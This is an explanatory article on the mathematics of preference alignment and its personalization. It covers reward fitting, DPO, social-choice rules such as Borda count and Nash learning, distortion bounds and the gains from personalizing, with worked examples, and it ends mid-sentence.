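# What personalized preference alignment optimizes: the formal problem of adapting a language model to individuals, groups and contexts

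## How does a language model learn from preferences in the first place?

Personalized preference alignment means adapting a language model's behaviour to what particular users prefer, instead of to one preference pooled from everybody. A training run can only maximize a number, so users' preferences have to be expressed as a formula. Writing that formula requires deciding whose preferences count, in which circumstances, how to infer them from feedback, and how far the model may change to satisfy them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's explanation of why it withdrew an update that made ChatGPT too flattering, gives a practical reason to personalize. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference".

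The standard formula does not account for the individual user. It is still the right place to start because the personalized versions mostly keep its parts and change what goes into them.

### The terms

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example that covers most of the vocabulary. The prompt, x, is a user's message saying that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. In a longer conversation, x includes everything said so far. A response, y, is any complete reply. Lambert contrasts a blunt one (practise, sleep, stop overthinking it) with a warm one that first acknowledges the stress and then suggests a single practice run. The policy, π(y|x), is the model treated as a rule that assigns each response a probability given the prompt. One policy might produce the blunt reply 30% of the time and the warm one 70%. The reward, r(x,y), is a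 number for how well a response satisfies a preference, say 2 for the warm reply and 1 for the blunt one. Nobody observes this number, so the developer estimates it from the choices people make.

A user, u, is the person whose preference is at issue, such as someone who dislikes sympathy from a machine and wants the blunt reply. A group, g, is a set of users whom the designer treats as sharing a preference, or to whom the designer owes some guarantee as a group. For example, beginners in programming may all want jargon explained. Context, c, means the circumstances of a request that change what the same user prefers. The nervous speaker may welcome the warm reply the evening before a speech but want two lines of advice ten minutes before going on stage. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes all three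 in its definition of the field, which covers preferences "across individuals, groups, and contexts".

### From comparisons to a reward

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for inferring a reward from people's choices instead of having a developer write down what a good reply is: people recognize acceptable behaviour far better than they can spell it out.

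*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, and later work treats its method as the baseline. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward function to the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to adjust the model so that its responses scored well on that function. The contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Preference training has since become one stage among several. Lambert describes it as mainly teaching style and subtle preferences that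 are hard to quantify, while a newer stage trains models on problems whose answers a program can check.

Turning choices into a reward requires an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference in reward:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

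The sign ≻ means "is preferable to" for whoever is choosing, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and reward gaps of 1, 2 and 3 give 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. Halpern and colleagues explain that the formula follows from assuming that each response has a fixed reward, that random noise from a Gumbel distribution is added to each reward at the moment of choice, and that the person picks the response with the larger total. Economists have long used the same model, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies as the binary logit model.

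A more general version multiplies the reward gap by a factor κ, which measures how closely a person's choices follow their utilities. Someone with a very large κ almost always picks the better response, while someone with κ near zero chooses almost at random. The standard version sets κ to 1, which is harmless as long as everyone has the same κ, because rescaling the reward has the same effect on the predicted choices as changing κ.

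Fitting the reward is then ordinary statistics. The data are triples (x, y⁺, y⁻), where y⁺ is the response that the annotator chose and y⁻ the one the annotator rejected. The developer looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which means minimizing

L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ) ],

with E standing for the average over the data. If the current reward puts the chosen response ahead by 1, that comparison contributes a loss of 0.31. If it puts the chosen response behind by 1, the loss is 1.31, and the fitting procedure pushes the two scores towards the right order. In practice r is usually a neural network, a copy of the language model whose last layer now outputs a single score.

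This loss depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a shift also leaves the best policy unchanged, so it does no harm in training. However, because the shift can differ between prompts, the fitted rewards can be used to rank two responses to the same prompt but not to tell which of two prompts received the better response.

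The model also cannot represent stable cycles, in which people mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that real choices contain such cycles, typically when different attributes decide different comparisons.

### The penalized objective

With a reward in hand, the obvious plan is to find the policy whose responses score highest. The standard objective subtracts a penalty first:

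maximize over π: E[ r(x,y) ] − β · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ]

The averages run over prompts x and, for the reward, over responses y that the policy π itself produces. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training, usually the one that already imitates good examples. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another: the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that π_ref would seldom have given. The number β, always positive, sets the price of each unit of divergence. (Conventions differ here. Halpern and colleagues write the same objective with the inverse of this number, so a larger value in their formula means a weaker penalty.)

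Training penalizes the policy for moving away from the old model mostly because r is an estimate. It is reliable for responses similar to those the annotators compared, and Rafailov and colleagues describe the penalty as a way to keep the policy in that region. Outside it, the policy can drift towards text that scores very well but that no reader would like. Ouyang and colleagues added their penalty for this reason. The penalty also preserves variety. Raheja and Pochhi note that without it, the best policy gives the single top-scoring response a probability of 1 and every other response 0.

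The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. For one prompt, write out the quantity to maximize as a sum over responses:

Σ π(y|x) · [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Take out a factor of −β and move the reward inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ] )

The expression in square brackets is nearly a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to 1. Divide it by its own sum, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), and call the result π_opt:

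π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to maximize then becomes

−β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_opt(·|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The last term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π_opt, which multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

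Suppose the reference policy gives the warm and the blunt reply a probability of 0.5 each, the warm one has a reward of 1, the blunt one has a reward of 0, and β = 0.5. The weights are 0.5 · e² ≈ 3.69 and 0.5 · e⁰ = 0.5, so the warm reply gets a probability of 3.69 / 4.19, or about 0.88. Subtracting the penalty from the average reward gives 0.88 − 0.16 = 0.72 for this policy, compared with 0.5 − 0 = 0.50 for leaving the policy at 0.5 and 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 for always giving the warm reply.

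Both β and the starting point strongly affect how often the best policy gives the better of two responses. The table shows this frequency for a fixed reward gap of 1.

| β | Reference gives the better response 50% of the time | Reference gives the better response 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

When β = 1 and the reference model is equally likely to give either reply, the policy gives the better reply exactly as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts people will choose it. Any smaller β exaggerates the preference, which is why Halpern and colleagues warn that small errors in the reward can become large ones in the policy. The right-hand column matters for people with unusual tastes because it shows that a style the reference model hardly ever produces stays rare under a moderate penalty, even if the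 reward clearly favours it.

### Skipping the reward model

The closed form is awkward to use directly. Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute, and so Ouyang and colleagues approached the optimum by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the model a little at a time. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round this, which they call Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). They read the closed form backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

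r(x,y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term with Z(x) cancels. Put what remains into the loss for fitting a reward, with the policy in training, π, in place of π_opt:

L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

This loss is defined directly on the policy, so the developer can minimize it on the recorded comparisons without a separate reward model or newly sampled responses. In the worked example, 0.5 · log(0.88/0.5) − 0.5 · log(0.12/0.5) comes to about 1, matching the reward gap from which the example started. Each training step makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly.

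Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality so long as the reference policy gives every response some probability. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, DPO did as well as or better than reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue. Both methods target the same penalized objective, but Raheja and Pochhi observe that DPO enforces the penalty only at the optimum and not during training, and they blame this for its tendency to overfit.

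### The assumption about users

Neither route mentions who made the choices. The triple (x, y⁺, y⁻) has no slot for u, although, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, remark, developers often do know which annotator supplied which comparison. Leaving that out amounts to an assumption, which Li and colleagues call preference uniformity:

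P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x, u) = P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) for every user u

Under this assumption, everyone has the same probability of preferring y₁. People may still choose differently, but only by chance, like repeated tosses of one biased coin. DPO makes the same assumption because it rewrites the reward without making it depend on the user. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) drops the assumption by giving each type of person a separate Bradley–Terry model, and Xie and colleagues drop it by making the user an argument of the reward, r(x,y,u).

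Li and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume that people share the same preferences about factuality and safety, but much less so about style. If Lambert is right that preference training is mainly for style, then this assumption is weakest for the main use of preference training.

The InstructGPT data offer limited support for it. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and predicted the choices of the group left out. Accuracy was 72.4% for the groups used in training and only slightly lower, 69.6%, for the group left out. But the contractors had all passed the same screening test, followed the same detailed instructions and put their questions to the researchers in a shared chat room, which would all tend to make their judgments more alike. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the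 preferences of "a specific group of people". The contractors also agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and we can't tell from that rate alone whether their disagreements were noise or real differences between people.

The same ambiguity affects the fitted reward. Suppose 100 users each compare the two replies to the nervous speaker once, and 73 choose the warm one. The fitted reward gap is then about 1. Different populations could produce these same recorded triples. All 100 users might lean mildly towards warmth, each picking the blunt reply about a quarter of the time. Or 73 might always want warmth and 27 never want it, in which case a gap of 1 describes none of them.

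## What does one shared objective do when people disagree?

A single reward fitted to people who disagree predicts the same preference probability for all of them. Li and colleagues prove that, for a single pair of responses, this probability equals the vote share in the training data. They describe this as majority voting, although the losing side still has some influence at this stage, since a 73% share produces a smaller reward gap than a 95% share. They also prove that the pooled probability is less accurate for the smaller group. If 73 users always want warmth and 27 never do, the pooled 73% is off by 27 percentage points for the larger group and 73 for the smaller one.

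### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less often. Richer students gain slightly, while poorer students lose advice they rely on to afford college.

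The numbers below are invented to illustrate such a case. Utility is what a response is really worth to a user, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Users | Share | Utility of general advice | Utility of grant advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income | 80% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Lower-income | 20% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Average over all users | | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Grant advice is better on average. But if all users choose whichever response they value more, general advice wins 80% of the votes, and the fitted reward puts it ahead by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Suppose the reference policy gives each kind of advice half the time. The penalized objective then has these results:

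| Policy | Chance of general advice | Utility, higher-income | Utility, lower-income | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Trained, β = 1 | 80% | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Trained, β = 0.5 | 94% | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Always grant advice | 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Training on these votes leaves users worse off on average than not training at all. With β = 1, the policy matches the 80/20 vote, as if the developer picked a user at random for each request and gave the response that user would choose, no matter who was asking. Economists call such a rule a random dictatorship. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) finds that pooled preference training can amount to one when annotators choose without noise. With a weaker penalty, the policy gives the majority's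 choice more than 80% of the time.

Income affected the votes in this example but never reached the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything of this sort hidden context. Writing h for it, the reward model sees only the average

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = E_h[ P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x, h) ].

The obvious example of h is the annotator's identity, but h can also be the day of the week, the criterion the annotator applied, or a momentary lapse of judgment.

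Hidden context also affects reward models trained on real data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both halves combined, without marking which criterion applied. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The harmlessness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, the helpfulness model for 52.4%, and the combined model for 25.1%.

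The proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible rewards for each response instead of one number. In one version, the response explained 89% and 77% of the variation in reward on the separate halves but only 53% on the mixture, so the method detected the conflict without any label for the criterion. In another version, scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its range lowered the 25.1% to 13.4% but reduced accuracy in judging helpfulness by two points. A developer can see from a wide range that judgments conflict, but not which user holds which view.

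### Borda count

With three or more responses, the fitted reward usually can't match every vote share. Three responses give three pairwise votes but only two independent reward gaps, so the fit has to compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks the responses by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that people prefer it to another candidate:

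B(y) = E_{y′}[ P(y ≻ y′) ]

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, the derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero, which works out to

E_{y′}[ σ( r(y) − r(y′) ) ] = B(y).

The fitted model may get individual votes wrong, but each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a higher Borda count always means a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

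The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly from the candidates, and a reward that can be set independently for each response. A small penalty on large rewards guarantees that the minimum exists. Real data contain only a few comparisons per prompt, and a real reward model can't set each reward independently, so Borda count describes the target of the fit better than its output.

In an example from *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), 23 users rank responses A, B and C as follows.

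| Number of users | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

Head to head, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Every user has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Borda count picks C, which wins 25 of its 46 comparisons, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and then picks A. Ranked pairs accepts the majority results in order from largest margin to smallest, skips any that would complete a cycle, and picks B. So even knowing everyone's ranking perfectly would not settle which response the model should favour.

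C wins under Borda count because few people rank it last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule rewards broad acceptability over strong support. Critics say this favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the sample. Suppose the developer's sample contains two versions of C that differ only in wording, and users are indifferent between them. B now wins 13 votes against each version of C and 11 against A, for a total of 37. Each version of C wins 10 votes against B, 15 against A and half of the 23 against the other version, for a total of 36.5. B overtakes C although no user's preferences have changed. This is a practical problem because language models often produce paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but it requires the developer to decide in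 advance how to measure similarity.

Developers often depart from Borda count, sometimes without meaning to. Many take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins. In the college example, the majority vote would erase the lower-income students' votes from the data. Restricting the form of the reward can cause other problems. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that Borda count always respects unanimous preferences but that no reward linear in fixed features of the responses can implement it. Halpern and colleagues report that a fitted linear reward can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less.

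### How far Arrow's theorem applies

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can have all the properties one might want, and Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies this theorem to training from human feedback. The theorem covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more responses into one transitive ranking. If such a rule ranks one response above another whenever everyone does, and ranks any two responses using only people's preferences between those two, it must always copy the same person's ranking.

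The theorem does not imply that preference training makes anyone a dictator. Borda count avoids having a dictator by violating the last condition, since its ranking of B and C depends on how each fares against A. The theorem also does not explain the college example, because with only two responses a simple majority vote satisfies all the conditions. Finally, it assumes a single ranking for everybody, which a developer does not need if it can serve users separately.

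Preference training also differs from elections in practice. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that voters in the standard theory rank all the candidates, whereas annotators compare only some responses and may not represent the population.

Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings. If a developer knew everyone's utilities on a common scale, ranking responses by average utility would satisfy Arrow's conditions, restated for utilities, without a dictator. Wojtowicz and colleagues justify adding up utilities with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi proved that if society's preferences obey the usual axioms of rational choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society maximizes a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and people can reject its premises.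 Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but anyone who cares about equality will prefer the first. Some methods, such as *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), maximize the reward of the worst-off group rather than the average.

### Why comparisons can't reveal average utility

Even a developer who wants to maximize average utility can't do it reliably from pooled comparisons. Suppose grant advice were worth 0.2 to the lower-income students instead of 1.0. The average utility of grant advice would drop from 0.60 to 0.44, making general advice the better response, but the vote would still be 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that for any learning algorithm, even one with unlimited comparisons, there is some population for which it gets the order of average utilities wrong.

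They also find that the fit gets the order right when users' deviations from the average utility are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each, as with ordinary random noise. In the college example, the deviations are not independent, because the students who gain most from grant advice gain least from general advice.

The same paper also shows that a response's Borda count, which the fit measures, is the average across users of its percentile among the candidates on each user's own scale. Grant advice is the lower-income students' favourite whether it is worth 0.2 or 1.0 to them, so its percentile is the same either way. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't see this insensitivity to intensity as simply a defect, because a method that gave full weight to intense preferences could serve a small group whose preferences are extreme and dangerous.

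Noise in people's choices recovers some of the lost information. Suppose users follow the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities and κ = 1. Higher-income students, who barely care, choose general advice only 52% of the time, while lower-income students choose it 29%. General advice gets 48% of the votes overall, so grant advice wins. General advice takes the lead only when κ exceeds about 5, because even people with weak preferences then choose fairly consistently.

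### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much this can reduce average utility. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that a training method produces. A ratio of 2 means that users get half the average utility they could have had. In the college example, always giving general advice has a ratio of 0.60/0.50 = 1.2. A method's distortion is its largest ratio over all possible populations.

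They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same κ. Most of their results use the quantity

D(κ) = (κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)),

which is 1.08 for κ = 1 and 5.0 for κ = 10. They regard κ = 4.6 as plausible, because it means that someone offered the best and the worst possible response picks the worst 1% of the time. D is then about 2.34.

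| Method | Distortion with no limit on leaving the reference policy | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based training, including DPO | More than D(κ), at most D(κ)²; at least about κ when κ is large | Can grow exponentially with κ |
| Nash learning from human feedback | D(κ) | D(κ) |
| Any method with one comparison per user | At least D(κ) | At least D(κ) |

The last row holds even with unlimited users, because the logistic curve is steepest near zero and then flattens out. At κ = 4.6, a very weak preference shifts a person's probability of choosing a response by 1.15 per unit of utility, while a full-strength preference shifts it by only 0.49 per unit. Weak preferences therefore affect the vote 2.34 times as much relative to their size. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority cares intensely about one response and everyone else very slightly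 prefers all the others. They balance the two groups so that every pairwise vote is tied. The minority's favourite then has D(κ) times the average utility of any other response, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from the others.

More information from each person can help. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the whole mix of preferences under certain structural assumptions.

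Reward-based training can do far worse when the policy has to stay near the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues show this with three responses. Most users love the popular one and get a little from the tolerable one, while only a tiny minority wants the niche one. Nearly all the comparisons involve the popular response. Because of the minority's votes, the niche response beats the popular one slightly more often than the tolerable one does, so the niche response gets a higher reward than the tolerable one. This does no harm if the policy can give the popular response. But if the reference policy almost never gives that response, the trained policy can't give it often either, and training favors the niche response over the tolerable one.

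If the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently, the distortion has no upper bound. The exponential result also relies on the compared responses being very different from those the reference policy usually gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses are sampled from the reference policy itself, which is closer to how OpenAI trained InstructGPT.

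### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback drops the reward and works with the pairwise votes directly. It treats training as a game between two policies, in which each gives a response and wins if a randomly chosen user prefers its response. The method looks for the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

π_Nash = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

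Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a user prefers the response from π. In practice, developers subtract a penalty from each player's score for departing from the reference policy, as in the standard objective. Halpern and colleagues explain that with a finite set of responses and no penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that assigns each candidate a probability instead of choosing a single winner. For the 23 users above, it chooses B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%, so the Borda count winner, C, is the least likely to be chosen. No other policy's responses would be preferred to this mixture's more than half the time.

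The proof that this achieves the best possible distortion takes only a few lines. Write U(π) for average utility. Because the logistic curve is steepest at zero, Gölz and colleagues can bound how often one policy beats another:

P(π ≻ π′) − ½ ≤ κU(π)/4 − (σ(κ) − ½)·U(π′)

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted opponent, including the one with the highest average utility. If π′ is that opponent, the left side of the inequality is at least zero, and rearranging gives U(π′)/U(π) ≤ D(κ). The proof for Borda count has to use the inequality twice, so its upper bound is D(κ)².

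Nash learning would not select the grant advice either, because with only two responses and no penalty, it always gives the majority's choice, as Borda count does. It uses the votes more cautiously, but they still don't record how much grant advice matters to the students who need it.

### Worst cases and actual data

A method may usually do better than its worst-case bound. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, argue more generally that the guarantees of classical voting theory ignore what real preferences look like and can exclude voting rules that work well in practice. One way to address this is to make narrower assumptions. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), for instance, considers only utilities that are linear in features of the responses, which makes the distortion measure robust to duplicates.

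Distortion also depends on where the utility scale starts. If every utility u in the college example became 0.5 + 0.5u and κ doubled, users would make each choice with the same probability as before. But the distortion of always giving general advice would fall from 1.2 to 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion on real ratings. They took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, treated the rescaled ratings as utilities, and gave each training method one simulated comparison per person. In these comparisons, people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, which makes κ and the theoretical bound infinite, but the measured distortion was much smaller. They calculated it separately for six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. Under Nash learning,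 distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28, which was worse than the 1.12 from serving the coffees at random with no training. Nash learning raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups.

A second experiment had the opposite result. Brodkey and colleagues had a language model play sixteen personas and rate six answers to why the sky is blue. Random choice did worst, at 1.74, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning, partly because two of the answers were factually wrong. This fits Li and colleagues' distinction between factuality and style. A shared objective helps everyone avoid answers that nearly everyone dislikes, but it can hurt some groups when the choice is a matter of taste.

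Both experiments are small, and neither included reward-based training, so we can't tell from them whether its larger worst-case losses occur in practice. In both, a policy that could treat groups differently had the lowest distortion for the worst-served group, 1.08 in the coffee experiment and 1.07 in the sky experiment.

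## What is the basic objective of personalized alignment?

Personalized alignment drops the requirement that everyone share one policy. Xie and colleagues write the objective as

π*_u = argmax over π_u of E[ r(x,y,u) ], for every user u

Here π_u is the policy for user u, and π*_u is the policy that maximizes the average on the right. The average is over prompts x and the responses y that π_u gives to them. The reward r(x,y,u) now measures how well a response satisfies user u. "For every user" means that each person has a separate maximization problem. If r were the same for everyone, all these problems would have the same solution.

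Separate policies don't have to be separate models. Xie and colleagues note that the policies often share parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, or come from a single model whose prompt includes information about the user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged. It generates N candidate responses and uses a scoring function to pick the one with the highest estimated reward for the user, a method called best-of-N sampling. This gives each user a different policy, but the choice is limited to responses the unchanged model produces. If the model writes in a user's favourite style 1% of the time, at least one of 16 candidates will be in that style only about 15% of the time.

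### Two other definitions

Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, define a personalized policy as a map

π: U × C → Y

from a user's preferences (U) and the context (C) to a response (Y). The best policy maximizes a utility R(π), which depends on the application.

This map returns a single response, whereas Xie and colleagues assign probabilities to responses. Without a penalty for departing from the reference policy, that makes little difference, because the best policy always gives a top-scoring response. Including context matters more, since it allows for the same person wanting different things at different times. The biggest difference is that Guan and colleagues leave the utility open, while Xie and colleagues build the user's satisfaction into the reward. Guan and colleagues apply their definition to advertising, where the utility is revenue, and to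 recommendation, where it is sustained engagement. A system that picks whichever reply is most likely to sell the user something would fit the general definition. For language models, Guan and colleagues specify that the utility combines universal values with personal preferences.

Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025), in *WikiPersonas*, define the objective through a dataset:

maximize over π_p: E[ π_p(y⁺|x,p) ], averaged over the comparisons in D_p

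Here p is a persona, and D_p holds comparisons specific to p. Tang and colleagues built such datasets for 50 famous people. GPT-4 wrote questions that each person might ask, a smaller model produced varied responses, and GPT-4 judged which response the person would prefer. Half the questions reflected the person's interests, and the rest covered subjects such as diet or politics, on which the researchers expected the personas to disagree.

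This objective has no explicit reward, so it counts only recorded responses and gives a policy no credit for a better response that the smaller model never produced. The rejected response y⁻ doesn't appear in the formula, but it does enter the training because Tang and colleagues use DPO. Each persona also has its own prompts, whereas Xie and colleagues average over the same prompts for everyone.

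### Satisfying a user and imitating one

Maximizing the probability of recorded text can also serve a different goal, which is to reproduce what a user would write or do. In similar notation, imitation means maximizing

E[ log π(a|x,u) ],

where a is the user's own action, such as a review they wrote or a film they chose. Xie and colleagues treat this as a separate field. A good imitation of the nervous speaker would be another panicked message, which is no help to the speaker. The objective of Tang and colleagues resembles imitation on paper, but y⁺ is a response that the persona would like to receive, not one that the persona would write.

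The two goals sometimes overlap. Xie and colleagues observe that in recommendation and review prediction, what people do correlates strongly with what they prefer, so predicting behaviour better also serves preferences better. But *From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that people's behaviour reflects conformity as well as their own interests, so a model that predicts purchases well may have learned what is popular rather than what each person prefers.

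Some personalization experiments reward a model for imitating users. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for identifying the next film in a user's history and for writing book reviews that resembled real users' reviews. Higher rewards on these tasks show better prediction, but they don't show that users would be more satisfied with a model's answers to their questions.

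Satisfying people also involves predicting how they will judge responses. Here too, the evidence is often indirect. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's choices for the famous personas 78% of the time, but they too were guessing what someone else would like. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) warns that feedback from simulated users may not match the satisfaction of the real participants in a conversation. It instead gives an automatic evaluator the original users' past ratings and checks the evaluator's predictions against held-out human ratings.

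### How much personalization can gain

If the rewards are right, personalization can't lower the best achievable average. Write J_u(π) for the average reward that user u gets from policy π, and take any shared policy π. For each user,

J_u(π) ≤ max over π′ of J_u(π′),

because π is itself one of the policies over which the maximum runs. Averaging both sides over users preserves the inequality. Since it holds for every shared policy, it holds for the best one:

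max over π of E_u[ J_u(π) ] ≤ E_u[ max over π of J_u(π) ]

The two sides are equal only if some single policy is best for every user.

In the college example, general advice is worth 0.6 to the higher-income 80% of students and 0.1 to the rest, while grant advice is worth 0.5 to the higher-income students and 1.0 to the rest. Giving each student the response that is better for them yields an average value of 0.8 · 0.6 + 0.2 · 1.0 = 0.68.

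| Policy | Average utility | Shortfall from 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| Each student's own best response | 0.68 | 0 |
| Grant advice for everyone, the best shared policy | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| General advice for everyone, the majority's choice | 0.50 | 0.18 |

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) evaluates personalized methods by this kind of shortfall, called regret, averaged over users and prompts. A better shared policy could recover 0.10 of the 0.18 lost by following the vote, so only the remaining 0.08 requires treating students differently. A researcher who compared a personalized model only with one trained on pooled votes would attribute the whole 0.18 to personalization.

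Compared with following the vote, personalizing the advice benefits only lower-income students. If the alternative is grant advice for everyone, only higher-income students benefit, because they no longer receive advice they can't use.

Zhang and colleagues prove the inequality for a choice between two options, counting how often users get the option they prefer. If z_u is the probability that user u prefers the first option, the gain from personalizing is

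E_u[ |z_u − ½| ] − | E_u[z_u] − ½ |.

They conclude that the gain typically grows as users disagree more. But users have to disagree about which option is better for there to be any gain. If half the users prefer the first option with probability 0.6 and the other half with probability 0.99, the gain is zero even though their preferences differ a good deal, because the first option is the right choice for all of them.

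The inequality also assumes that the developer knows which group each user belongs to. Suppose the system guesses each student's income group correctly with probability q, whichever group the student belongs to, and gives the advice that suits its guess. The average utility is then 0.42 + 0.26q, which exceeds 0.60 only when q is above about 69%. Below that, giving everyone grant advice is better. A developer who knew q could ignore the guesses in that case and lose nothing, but one who relied on them would make students worse off on average.

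This may help explain why experimental results are mixed. Kang cites studies in which personalized methods beat shared baselines, and another in which the baselines often did as well or better at both predicting preferences and producing good responses.

### Matching responses to users

Guan and colleagues relate personal policies to a shared one by the identity

π_s(y|c) = E_u[ π_p(y|u,c) ],

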